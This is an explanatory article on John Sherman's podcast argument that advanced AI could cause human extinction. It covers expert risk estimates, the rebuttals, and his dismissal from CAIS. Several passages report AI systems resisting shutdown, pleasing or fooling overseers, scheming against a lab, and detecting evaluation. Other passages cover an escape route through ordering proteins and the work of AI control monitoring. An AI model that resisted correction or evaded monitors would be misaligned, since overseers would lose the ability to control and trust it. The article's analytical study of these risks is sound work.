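# John Sherman's public case that advanced AI threatens human extinction

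## The argument as Sherman first made it in late 2023, and how its premises stand now

John Sherman is a former television journalist from Baltimore who hosts *For Humanity*, a podcast about the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone. He started it in October 2023 for listeners with no technical background, and at first he covered nothing else. He argues that a few companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, without knowing how to control it and without asking the rest of humanity. He took the whole argument from researchers and the companies' own leaders, and set out to bring it to people who would never read either.

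A friend who profiled Sherman for Brockel Press in November 2023 wrote that he had won a Peabody Award at 29, a duPont-Columbia Award, a national Emmy and sixteen regional Emmys. By then Sherman had left news and was running a company called Storyfarm. He told the friend that in March 2023, after the release of the AI model GPT-4, he came across an article on TIME's website that changed his outlook on the future more than he had thought possible. He described himself as an optimist and a lover of technology.

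In the quoted passage, Sherman gives neither the title nor the author of what he read. The friend names Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had worked on AI safety for more than twenty years. This is very probably right, since Yudkowsky's essay appeared in TIME on March 29, 2023, two weeks after GPT-4 was released. The Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, which announced a job he held briefly in May 2025, says only that he read about existential risk and became alarmed.

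### What Yudkowsky argued

Yudkowsky was answering an open letter that asked the labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME, he wrote that his worry was AI that surpasses human intelligence. He argued that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, or about sentient life at all, and that if it didn't care, it would treat humans as raw material, even without hating anyone or being conscious: "you are made of atoms it can use for something else."

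Yudkowsky expected humanity to lose any contest with superhuman AI outright, as a ten-year-old loses at chess to a top program. He argued that keeping the AI inside a computer would not help for long, because laboratories already accept DNA sequences by email and make proteins to order, so an AI with an internet connection could start building things in the physical world. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. Getting to the AI of 2023 had taken more than sixty years, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He concluded that if it is built under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will most likely die.

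A reader can accept much of this without accepting "most likely". Yudkowsky offered analogies for that step but no calculation.

Yudkowsky's remedy was an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on the computing power anyone may use, lowered over time, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Critics called the airstrike line a call for violence. Within two days Yudkowsky added notes explaining that he meant lawful force to back a treaty and was not proposing first use of nuclear weapons. The dispute was still going in 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, the podcaster Shapira argued that every enforceable treaty is backed by force. His guest, the engineer John Alioto, replied that the proposal makes no exception for countries that never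 signed, and that when people use violent rhetoric, others stop listening to everything else they say.

### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, two months after the essay, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The statement is the best-known document on the subject Sherman would later take up. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

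The statement carried weight because of who signed it. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three leading labs, all signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but the forum announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* noted at the time that none from Meta had.

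The sentence gives no probability or date. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but worth guarding against could sign it, and so could someone who expects it within five years. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, used similarly cautious wording, saying that future AIs "could" threaten human existence and that governments should take that seriously while also dealing with misinformation and malicious use.

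### The case in six premises

Sherman released seven episodes between October 30 and December 14, 2023. The show notes, collected in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity*, are promotional text, blunter than most people are in conversation. Put in order, they yield this argument:

1. The labs are building superintelligence. In the notes to episode 2, today's systems will soon have "superintelligent children".
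2. Nobody can align it. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and episode 2 is about how far researchers are from managing that.
3. Nobody can see inside it. Episode 3 takes up interpretability, the research that tries to read from a model's internal workings why it does what it does. Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI executive Connor Leahy appear in it, describing current systems as black boxes.
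4. The labs race on regardless. From the trailer to episode 1: "And yet they keep making it faster and stronger."
5. Their leaders admit the danger.
6. The public never consented. This is the theme of episode 7, in which Sherman asks mothers what they think of "30-something tech dudes" who behave as if they had permission to gamble with other people's children.

Episodes 4 and 5 are one long interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks lasting control of superintelligence is impossible, but Sherman also asks what would follow if the worried researchers were wrong. Episode 6 replays a public debate.

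The notes describe the show as neither journalism nor opinion. They say it "simply strings together the existing facts" and underscores "the unthinkable probable outcome". The word "probable" is hard to reconcile with that description, because the lab leaders agreed only that there is a risk of extinction, while Yudkowsky called it the most likely result. Sherman's case therefore takes its authority from the lab leaders and its level of alarm from Yudkowsky.

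This problem affects the sixth premise less than the others. If the people building a technology say it might kill everyone, the public has a claim to be asked about it, even if the chance is small.

### Why a system might resist control

Premises 1 to 4 are not enough to show that advanced AI threatens extinction, because a machine that nobody can steer might just be useless. The argument also needs a reason why the machine would work against the people trying to steer it. Bengio gave the standard one in an interview with The Hub (2023).

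A system with an ordinary goal, such as finishing a list of sums, has a reason to stay on, because the sums stay undone if someone switches it off halfway. The same reasoning applies to almost any other task. Staying on is easier for a system that controls its surroundings, including the people who can reach the switch, so it has a reason to please or fool them. Bengio's second point was that people are bad at writing down what they want. Whatever they specify will differ somewhat from what they meant, and a capable system can turn a small difference into a large one. Sherman later added his own argument, which starts from curiosity.

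In the comments on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one critic questioned how much this proves, drawing on a draft paper about agents with random desires. Such an agent is "biased" towards an action if it picks that action with a probability above 1/N, where N is the number of actions open to it. If there are a thousand options and the bias doubles the chance, the chance is still only 0.2 percent. Another commenter replied with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system given an incomplete objective will often push whatever its designers left out to an extreme value. Engineers do not choose goals at random, so 0.2 percent is not an estimate of the real danger. A weaker version of the critic's point still holds, because Bengio's reasoning identifies a tendency, but we need further evidence about actual systems to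 say how strong it is.

### "As soon as 2 years"

In his early material, Sherman said that the makers of AI "openly admit" their work could kill all humans in as little as two years.

OpenAI did make this admission. Its chief executive had signed the statement, and in July 2023 the company wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that the company had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI. The post contains both premises 2 and 5, although OpenAI had commercial reasons to put them more softly.

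The notes to episode 1 of Sherman's show put extinction "2-10 years" away, the range he also gave his friend, but from episode 3 onwards the notes put it at two years. Nothing in the extinction statement supports either figure. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, which fits the longer range, but its arrival is a different event from extinction. When Amodei spoke of two to three years in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that same July, he was talking about AI that could help many more people carry out large biological attacks. Tegmark, who does not run a lab, told The Hub in June that many people expected superhuman intelligence in two years or sooner. Sherman may have based his shorter figure on forecasts of that kind, treating the arrival of superhuman AI and human extinction as the same event. On this evidence, the labs' leaders admitted that extinction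 was possible, but Sherman added the two-year date himself.

By late 2025, two years had passed since the first episodes. That does not refute Sherman, because "as soon as" sets only an earliest date, which also makes his claim nearly impossible to disprove. In June 2026, the description of The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* still used the October 2023 wording, "2-10 years", so a new listener would count from a date nearly three years later than the first audience did.

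### The opposing case

For episode 6, Sherman cut together highlights of the Munk Debate, held in Toronto on June 22, 2023, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark spoke for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shares the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Bengio. Sherman called the sides "Team Save Us" and "Team Kill Us". The second label is unfair to LeCun and Mitchell, who don't think AI will kill anyone. All four speakers set out their positions for The Hub shortly before the debate.

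LeCun regards safety as an engineering problem that nobody can solve yet because the machine does not exist. He compares asking for safe superintelligence in 2023 to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He expects engineers to build such systems step by step, in sandboxes, and not to build them if they cannot make them safe. He also thinks people project their own politics onto machines. In his view, humans want to dominate because they evolved in hierarchies, as baboons did, while orangutans did not and have no such desire.

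The orangutan example is a good answer to the fear that intelligence brings a desire for power. It is a weaker answer to Bengio's argument, which doesn't require that desire, only a task that being switched off would interrupt. Tegmark replied to the assurance that nobody will build an unsafe system by pointing to what companies had already done. Researchers had warned for years against connecting powerful AI to the internet, teaching it to code or letting it learn to manipulate people, and companies had done all three under commercial pressure.

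Despite the label "Kill Us", LeCun also conceded that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would be "intrinsically unsafe" if scaling them up produced human-level intelligence. He did not believe it would, and bet that they would disappear within five years, by mid-2028. In late 2026 the leading systems are still large language models and are much more capable, so for now the labs are following the approach LeCun considered dangerous.

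Mitchell objected to the evidence. The press had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out bots. She found that a person had prompted the model at every step and that it could not access the web. She said these systems have no desires or agency, and that people see a mind in them because they produce language. She thought misuse by bad actors was the only plausible route to catastrophe, and doubted even that, because societies have many layers of protection against sudden shocks.

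Mitchell's correction of the CAPTCHA story was fair, but her general point about agency is weaker now. Labs sell AI agents that act on computers for long stretches without a human typing in each step. Bengio granted in 2023 that the models of the time lacked deliberate reasoning, and said that adding it might take a few years or a few decades. Companies have since built reasoning models that work through a problem before they answer. Mitchell's argument from resilience has held up better. The best reply to it is Tegmark's picture of a slow defeat, in which firms, armies and governments hand over decisions to AI one at a time because they would otherwise lose to rivals that do. The layers of protection would then have no sudden shock to stop. Mitchell saw no evidence that this was coming.

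On misuse, LeCun argued that good people far outnumber bad ones and have more money, so they will have the more powerful AI. Bengio thought that once very capable systems were easy to get, someone would almost certainly give them catastrophic instructions, on purpose or by mistake. Sherman's six premises don't cover this risk, which would remain even if somebody solved alignment.

In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, answered the extinction statement by saying that the threats that worried him were pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and that AI would be a key part of the solution to them. That October he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, and that strict licensing would suit them. Mitchell had similarly remarked that the power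 to destroy humanity is great marketing for a product. Self-interest is a reason to discount what chief executives say, but it does not explain the position of Bengio, a university professor who said he had changed his mind after seeing what GPT-4 could do. Bengio thought the timing hardly mattered, because even if superhuman AI were twenty years away, preparation would take that long.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they were open to changing their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing to the opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, which implies a final split of 64 to 36 and made them the winners under the rules. The voting system had failed in the hall and people voted afterwards by email, so such a small shift could easily be due to who happened to reply. A notice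 from Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but a net swing doesn't show how many people moved in each direction. Most of the self-selected Toronto audience supported the motion both before and after the debate.

### Control and the race in 2026

Sherman returned to premises 2 and 3 in a June 2026 episode with Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research and used to work at Anthropic. According to The AI Risk Network's summary of the episode, Ladish reported that AI models sometimes resist being shut down. Bengio's argument, which in 2023 was still about hypothetical machines, predicts this behavior.

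Ladish cautioned that current models do not yet appear to have strong long-term goals, which he thought left a narrow window for doing the hard work. Resisting an interruption to a current task is far from planning for years against one's makers. He also credited interpretability with real progress, since researchers can now sometimes detect that a model is considering whether it is being tested, even when its output doesn't show it. The claim in episode 3 that "No one has any clue how they work inside" is therefore out of date, although Ladish thinks the field is nowhere near where it needs to be. Sherman's guests do not all agree on whether interpretability is improving. In the December 2025 notes collected by My Podcast Data, the physicist and congressman Bill Foster explains how it is "collapsing" as models evolve.

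Ladish also had a newer worry, that agents now write hundreds of thousands of lines of code and engineers do not read it all. He admitted that he does not read what his own agents produce. People increasingly use AI to check AI, which he finds acceptable for low-stakes work but much less acceptable for alignment research.

His account of the race supports premise 4 but makes the people involved seem less villainous. He told Sherman that many people at the labs care about getting this right, but that the incentives reward speed and most of the worried employees stay. A few leave, and he mentioned Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who reportedly gave up a large amount of equity so that he could speak freely. In 2026, Jacob Coxon also resigned from Anthropic, and lab employees wrote a letter in July. Resignations and letters do not change the training schedule unless management decides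 to change it.

One company, Anthropic, did change it. Dario Amodei (November 2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

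The delay is evidence against the strongest version of premise 4, that the labs never slow down for anything. It also slightly supports LeCun's claim that builders would hold back when safety required it. But Anthropic acted alone, and its delay lasted only weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated with a model that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

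## Expert risk estimates and Sherman's own 75%, 2024 to early 2025

In his first episodes, Sherman called extinction probable but gave no figure. By September 2024 he put his p(doom) at 75 percent. The term is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In April 2026 he put it at 75 to 80 percent, on a timeline of two to five years.

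Sherman gave his first figure, 75 percent, on September 4, 2024, while hosting a debate between two returning guests. Yampolskiy put the risk at 99.999 percent, and the podcaster Liron Shapira put it at 50. In its notes, The AI Risk Network described Sherman's figure as "unrelated to their numbers" and gave no reasoning for it. Compared with his guests' estimates, Sherman's sounded moderate. Shapira remarked in *Doom Debates* that he is rarely less gloomy than his opponent. Sherman's estimate would have sounded extreme next to that of the economist Robin Hanson, whom Shapira had debated two months earlier and who put the risk below 1 percent.

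In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, Shapira talks about living with a 50 percent chance that civilization ends by 2040. At a conference in June 2026, he made his case in three steps: godlike superintelligence is coming soon, nobody will align the first ones, and even an aligned one leads to a lethal equilibrium. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that superintelligence arrives early enough to end civilization by 2040, a 50 percent chance that its makers fail to align it, and a 25 percent chance that things go fatally wrong even if they succeed. The total risk is then 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 50 percent. Halving the first number halves the total, so a disagreement about timing alone can produce very different estimates.

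### Why Yampolskiy is nearly certain

In his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, Yampolskiy argues that a complete explanation of a very capable system's decision would be too complex for a person to follow, and a simple one would leave out things that mattered. He also argues that people cannot predict the particular moves of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goal. He concludes that nobody can verify that such a system will stay under control. Control would also have to last forever, without a single fatal error, while the system makes billions of decisions and modifies itself.

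This leads to so many nines because any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually makes failure nearly certain. If the chance of losing control is 1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of keeping control for a century and less than a 1 percent chance of keeping it for five centuries.

The main objection is that the risk need not stay constant. If it is 10 percent in the first century and halves every century after that because people learn, the chance of never losing control stays above 80 percent, however long humanity lasts. Yampolskiy has good grounds for saying that nobody can guarantee control, but most people fly even though engineers cannot guarantee that an airliner will never crash. His argument also gives no timeframe, so it lends little support to a forecast about the next five years.

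His exact figure varies with the source. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9 percent, and TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives 99.999999 percent. The second figure implies a chance of survival 100,000 times smaller than the first. No evidence about AI could support such a fine distinction, so it is simplest to read all these numbers as "certain".

Later that September, Sherman interviewed Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research and works on the more modest question of whether a lab can use powerful models safely before anyone has aligned them. Shlegeris assumes that a model may be working against the lab, and tries to build monitoring and restrictions that hold even if it is. This could work for a while on systems not far beyond human ability, even if Yampolskiy is right about everything that comes later. Because a warning helps only if somebody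 acts on it, they also discussed what would happen if a lab caught a model scheming.

Sherman made his own, shorter argument against control in the April 2026 episode. According to The AI Risk Network's summary, he asked the documentary filmmaker Daniel Roher why, if curiosity is at the core of intelligence, a system a million times smarter than people would tolerate their control. Roher replied that something so smart could equally become a benevolent guide. He preferred to talk about what people can do now.

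Roher's reply exposes a gap, because curiosity might give a system a reason to escape its limits but not obviously a reason to kill anyone. In August 2024 Shapira argued against the opposite inference, that curiosity would make an AI value humans. Bengio's argument about unfinished tasks better supports Sherman's conclusion because it does not depend on what a machine finds interesting.

### What researchers and lab leaders estimate

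Most AI researchers are much less alarmed than anyone in the September debate. In the fall of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, and in January 2024 they reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 1,321 estimates of the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

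AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that the researchers used four versions of the question. The median was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. That is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the different versions, but a median twice as high for the narrower risk suggests that few had a settled number in mind.

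Sherman's probability of 75 percent equals odds of 3 to 1, and the typical respondent's 5 percent equals odds of 1 to 19, so the odds differ by a factor of 57. To move from 5 percent to 75 percent, a person would need evidence 57 times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not.

Groups already worried about AI give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety gave a median estimate of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a Harvard event, asked a slightly different question before it began, gave an average of 50.5 percent. Sherman's 75 percent is higher than the averages even among these people, who chose to work on the danger or attend an event about it, and his deadline is much nearer.

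*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, so some of the 5 percent estimates may come from people who have never thought hard about the question. The safety specialists' higher estimates do not settle the matter either, because people who find the arguments convincing are more likely to go on studying them.

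In October 2025, the show used a lower number. Sherman interviewed Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember sponsoring a bill to regulate frontier AI, and The AI Risk Network wrote that researchers estimate "up to a 10% chance of extinction". Ten percent is close to the typical answer, though slightly high, but it is not an upper limit. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of the surveyed researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as serious as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the 38 percent figure assumes someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task.

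Named individuals have given estimates across almost the whole range, and they are often estimating different things. The table also includes estimates collected in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

| Person | Estimate | Of what | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Sherman | 75–80% | "catastrophic outcomes" | Two to five years from April 2026 | The AI Risk Network |
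| Liron Shapira | 50% | End of civilization | 2040 | Shapira |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization, misuse included | Not stated | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not stated | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade of September 2026 | Axios |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | "Doom" | Not stated | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

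One person's estimate can double depending on the event being estimated. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, often appears in such lists at 46 percent. In his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, 46 percent was his probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability that most humans die in that period at 20 percent.

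Elon Musk has given figures of up to 30 percent. Sam Altman has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, without giving a percentage. The lab leaders who give numbers are well below Sherman's 75 percent. His estimate is much closer to that of Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists at over 80 percent.

Hubinger's estimate supports Sherman's case most, even though it is far lower than Sherman's own. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, and he specified both extinction and a date. He also said the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. By contrast, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who signed the extinction statement, told Shapira that humanity is "screwed" but not doomed.

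### A deadline of two to five years

Sherman's 75 percent figure is more extreme than it sounds because of its short deadline. Spread evenly over five years, the risk comes to about 24 percent a year, since a 76 percent chance of surviving each year leaves roughly a 25 percent chance of surviving all five. Over two years, it comes to 50 percent a year. By comparison, Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year, and Shapira's 50 percent by 2040, counted from 2026, is just under 5 percent a year.

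Sherman's two statements are nineteen months apart. The 2024 notes gave no deadline, but if he already had five years in mind, a steady yearly risk would have left about 61 percent for the remaining time by April 2026. He instead gave 75 to 80 percent for a new window. A steady yearly risk would justify that, and so might AI's progress in the meantime, but the window has moved later as time has passed, as the show's "2-10 years" did.

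Those uneventful months are only weak evidence against his estimate. A 75 percent risk of catastrophe over five years implies a 64 percent chance of getting through them safely, while a 1 percent annual risk implies 98 percent. Survival therefore shifts the odds toward the lower estimate by a factor of about 1.5. Sherman's April 2026 forecast will be easier to judge. He gave a 20 to 25 percent chance of reaching April 2031 without a catastrophe.

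### Whether the numbers mean anything

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Hinton himself says anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids from past impacts and known physics, but nobody has a record of past AI extinctions or an accepted theory for calculating the risk. Shapira accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, in which a number expresses a degree of belief and doesn't have to be based on past frequencies.

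Shapira is right that a person can hold such a belief coherently, but other people still need a reason to trust it, usually a track record. In October 2024, Sherman interviewed Deger Turan, the chief executive of Metaculus, a platform where people post forecasts and earn scores once the outcomes are known. The show's notes incorrectly call it a prediction market. With enough questions, it is possible to check whether the things a forecaster calls 75 percent likely happen three times in four. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to score them.

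A good forecasting record on other subjects may not carry over to AI either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3 percent. The same superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. This is a reason to distrust their low estimate of extinction risk, though it does not show how much higher the right one is.

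A p(doom) shows how worried someone is and what they would accept to prevent it. Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Sherman could argue that the public should object to such a risk even if he put it at 10 percent instead of 75. But the number matters a great deal to the choice of remedy, because a government that believed the risk was 24 percent a year would accept sacrifices it would never accept at 1 percent.

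### Guests who disagreed, and the reply to Brooks

Guests on a podcast about AI risk are not a representative sample of experts, so agreement among them is weak evidence of what the field thinks. Sherman did invite people who disagreed with him. Daniel Faggella, who founded the research firm Emerj, came on in September 2024 to ask how AI could become humanity's "worthy successor". He and Sherman disagree about values, which no estimate of the probability of extinction can settle. If a successor can be worthy, the end of human rule is not automatically a disaster, whereas Sherman starts from parents' wish for their children to live. In February 2025 Sherman also interviewed Jad Tarifi, a former leader on Google's first generative AI team, whose company wants to see trillions of intelligent robots by 2035.

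He was less patient with David Brooks of the *New York Times*, whose July 2024 column was headlined "Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't". The column had "pissed John off quite much", according to the notes for an episode two weeks later. Sherman opened that episode with a personal message to Brooks, then went through the column line by line with Shapira.

Brooks argued that AI will never replace human intelligence. If he were right, there would be no superintelligence to fear. *Critique of 'Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't' by David Brooks*, written by another reader, objects that Brooks names no testable ability that AI will always lack. For him to be right, evolution must have produced some capacity that science can never reproduce. This is a good answer to "never", but it doesn't address whether superintelligence is two years away or fifty, and Sherman's estimate is most open to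 challenge on timing. Brooks's argument also doesn't support his headline, since an AI that lacks some human capacity could still help someone build a biological weapon.

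## His appointment and dismissal at the Center for AI Safety, May 2025

Sherman wanted to take his case beyond the podcast. In March 2025 he asked the Future of Life Institute on air for $10 million to make AI risk a subject that families discuss over dinner. The institute is the nonprofit behind the open letter that Yudkowsky had declined to sign. In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit that published the extinction statement, hired Sherman to do much the same work as its Director of Public Engagement and national spokesperson.

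The Center for AI Safety said in its announcement that Sherman would turn AI risk into a "kitchen-table conversation". He would start new podcasts that used humor and parental instinct to reach people far from the policy world, and run campaigns with emotional video ads, influencers, print placements and local organizing. *For Humanity* had gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in eighteen months. Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the public deserved to know about superintelligence and to have a say in it, which is the sixth premise of Sherman's original argument.

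Sherman's own statement in the announcement was much harsher. He said that extinction from AI was "quite literally your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered", and that building such machines needed to stop. CAIS published this statement under its own name, so graphic language alone can hardly be why it dismissed him soon afterwards.

He held the job for about a month at most. The notes to his May 12 episode still listed his CAIS title, but the notes to his June 5 episode did not, so CAIS probably dismissed him between those dates.

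### The remarks about the labs

CAIS dismissed Sherman over remarks he had made on his podcast about the public and the AI labs. His friend and frequent guest Liron Shapira spread the news on X. People who discussed it afterwards gave two versions of the remarks. In one, Sherman predicted that members of the public would try to destroy the labs if they understood how great the risk was. In the other, he said that people should burn the labs down and that their employees should go to jail for attempted murder.

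Both versions are paraphrases, and neither is enough to establish whether he called for arson. A person talking for hours can easily slide from saying what people would do to saying what they ought to do, and only his exact words, in context, could show which he meant.

The demand for jail, if Sherman made it, is less unusual than it sounds. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*, published in April 2026, asks why executives who say they have built something that could end the world do not leave the hearing in handcuffs. That demand calls for action by prosecutors and courts, which arson would bypass.

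Even the milder version was awkward for CAIS. On this account, Sherman had said that people would attack the labs if they understood the truth, and CAIS had just hired him to make them understand it. His prediction implied that a successful campaign would lead to attacks. An employer could reasonably object to that without believing that he wanted it to happen.

CAIS explained the dismissal in a short post on X. One commenter thought the post could only mean either that CAIS was giving in to public pressure or that it had not known Sherman said such things and considered them a reason to dismiss him. Neither reflects well on CAIS, since the episodes were public and its announcement of his appointment had praised the show.

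### The argument over his dismissal

The dismissal started a dispute on the main online forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously. Sherman's defenders said that he was describing a reaction, and that CAIS had put respectability above candor. One thought the decision was also bad public relations, because it suggested that the people campaigning against him had a point. Another compared him to someone who says he wishes an accidental nuclear explosion would be small but fears a chain reaction, and is then accused of wishing for a small explosion. The comparison works if Sherman regretted the reaction he was predicting, but not if he approved of it.

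Some commenters were more torn. One said that an advocacy group has to compromise on its message to build alliances and pass laws, and that a remark like this could make its other employees' jobs harder. This commenter thought people needed to say what Sherman had said, but perhaps at another organization. Another counted CAIS as one of perhaps two groups that push for AI legislation, speak openly about extinction and are still respectable enough for large donors, but suspected that the firing was a mistake anyway.

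The point about alliances justifies the dismissal better than anything else in the thread. CAIS had made Sherman its national spokesperson, so a lawmaker who met its staff would have had good reason to ask whether they agreed with him. CAIS could decide that someone else should speak for it without finding his prediction false or wicked.

In November 2025, Sherman's main critic on the forum argued that a public speaker addresses everyone who is listening, including people who are unwell or already inclined to violence, and that Sherman's remarks came dangerously close to incitement. The critic also held that ideas from the AI safety world had already played some part in as many as six killings. A defender cited *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the 1969 case in which the US Supreme Court protected even the advocacy of violence unless the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely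 to succeed. Sherman's reported remarks fall well short of that threshold, but the critic was asking whether they were responsible, and legal speech can still be irresponsible.

The critic is concerned about rare listeners, so one defender's remark that the podcast had not made him any more violent does little to answer the concern. If one person in 100,000 were ready to act on such talk (an invented rate), an audience of 150,000 would contain one or two of them. Nobody knows the true rate, or how often a speaker influences such people.

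### Whether a high estimate commits anyone to violence

The quarrel stems from an older accusation that people who claim a high p(doom) must be either insincere or dangerous, because anyone who really believed it would already be attacking data centers. With about eight billion people alive, the reasoning goes, an attack that lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average, which seems to outweigh almost any harm it could do.

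The calculation assumes that the attack would lower the risk. The usual reply is that it would not, because several companies in more than one country are building these systems, and each can replace an executive or rent another office. An arsonist could at most delay one company while the others continued.

People who worry about extinction also say that violence would discredit them. If an attack made lawmakers less willing to listen, and so raised the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, then by the same arithmetic it would cause eight million expected deaths. High stakes therefore give no general license to act. They make misjudging an action's effect more harmful, and someone relying on a number that Hinton calls a wild guess is poorly placed to rule out such mistakes.

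The argument from discredit is one of the main practical reasons for restraint, but it is weaker for people with short deadlines, and Sherman's have always been short. A good reputation is useful to a movement only while there is time to use it. Someone who expects to have decades can wait for a treaty, but someone who expects the end within two years may conclude that persuasion has failed and that there is nothing left to protect.

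Neither reply addresses the moral objection, which comes first for most people. Believing that a catastrophe is likely doesn't give anyone permission to kill, and many people who thought nuclear war likely during the Cold War went on marches. Shapira, who puts the risk at 50 percent, says he has never called for violence, because he counts airstrikes to enforce a treaty as law enforcement.

So a high estimate does not logically commit anyone to violence. Some people may still conclude that it does, and two later cases are relevant to how real that danger is.

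### The threat of November 2025 and the attack on Altman's home

Four days after the critic's warning on the forum, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), published in *Fortune*, callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old cofounder of the protest group Stop AI, was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". He had belonged to Pause AI, which campaigns legally for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs its American sister organization, said she threw him and his cofounder out because they wanted to commit illegal acts of civil disobedience.

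Before the threat, Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another leader of Stop AI during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026. City Journal, in an otherwise unfriendly commentary, gave Stop AI credit for publicizing his disappearance and warning the police about his intentions.

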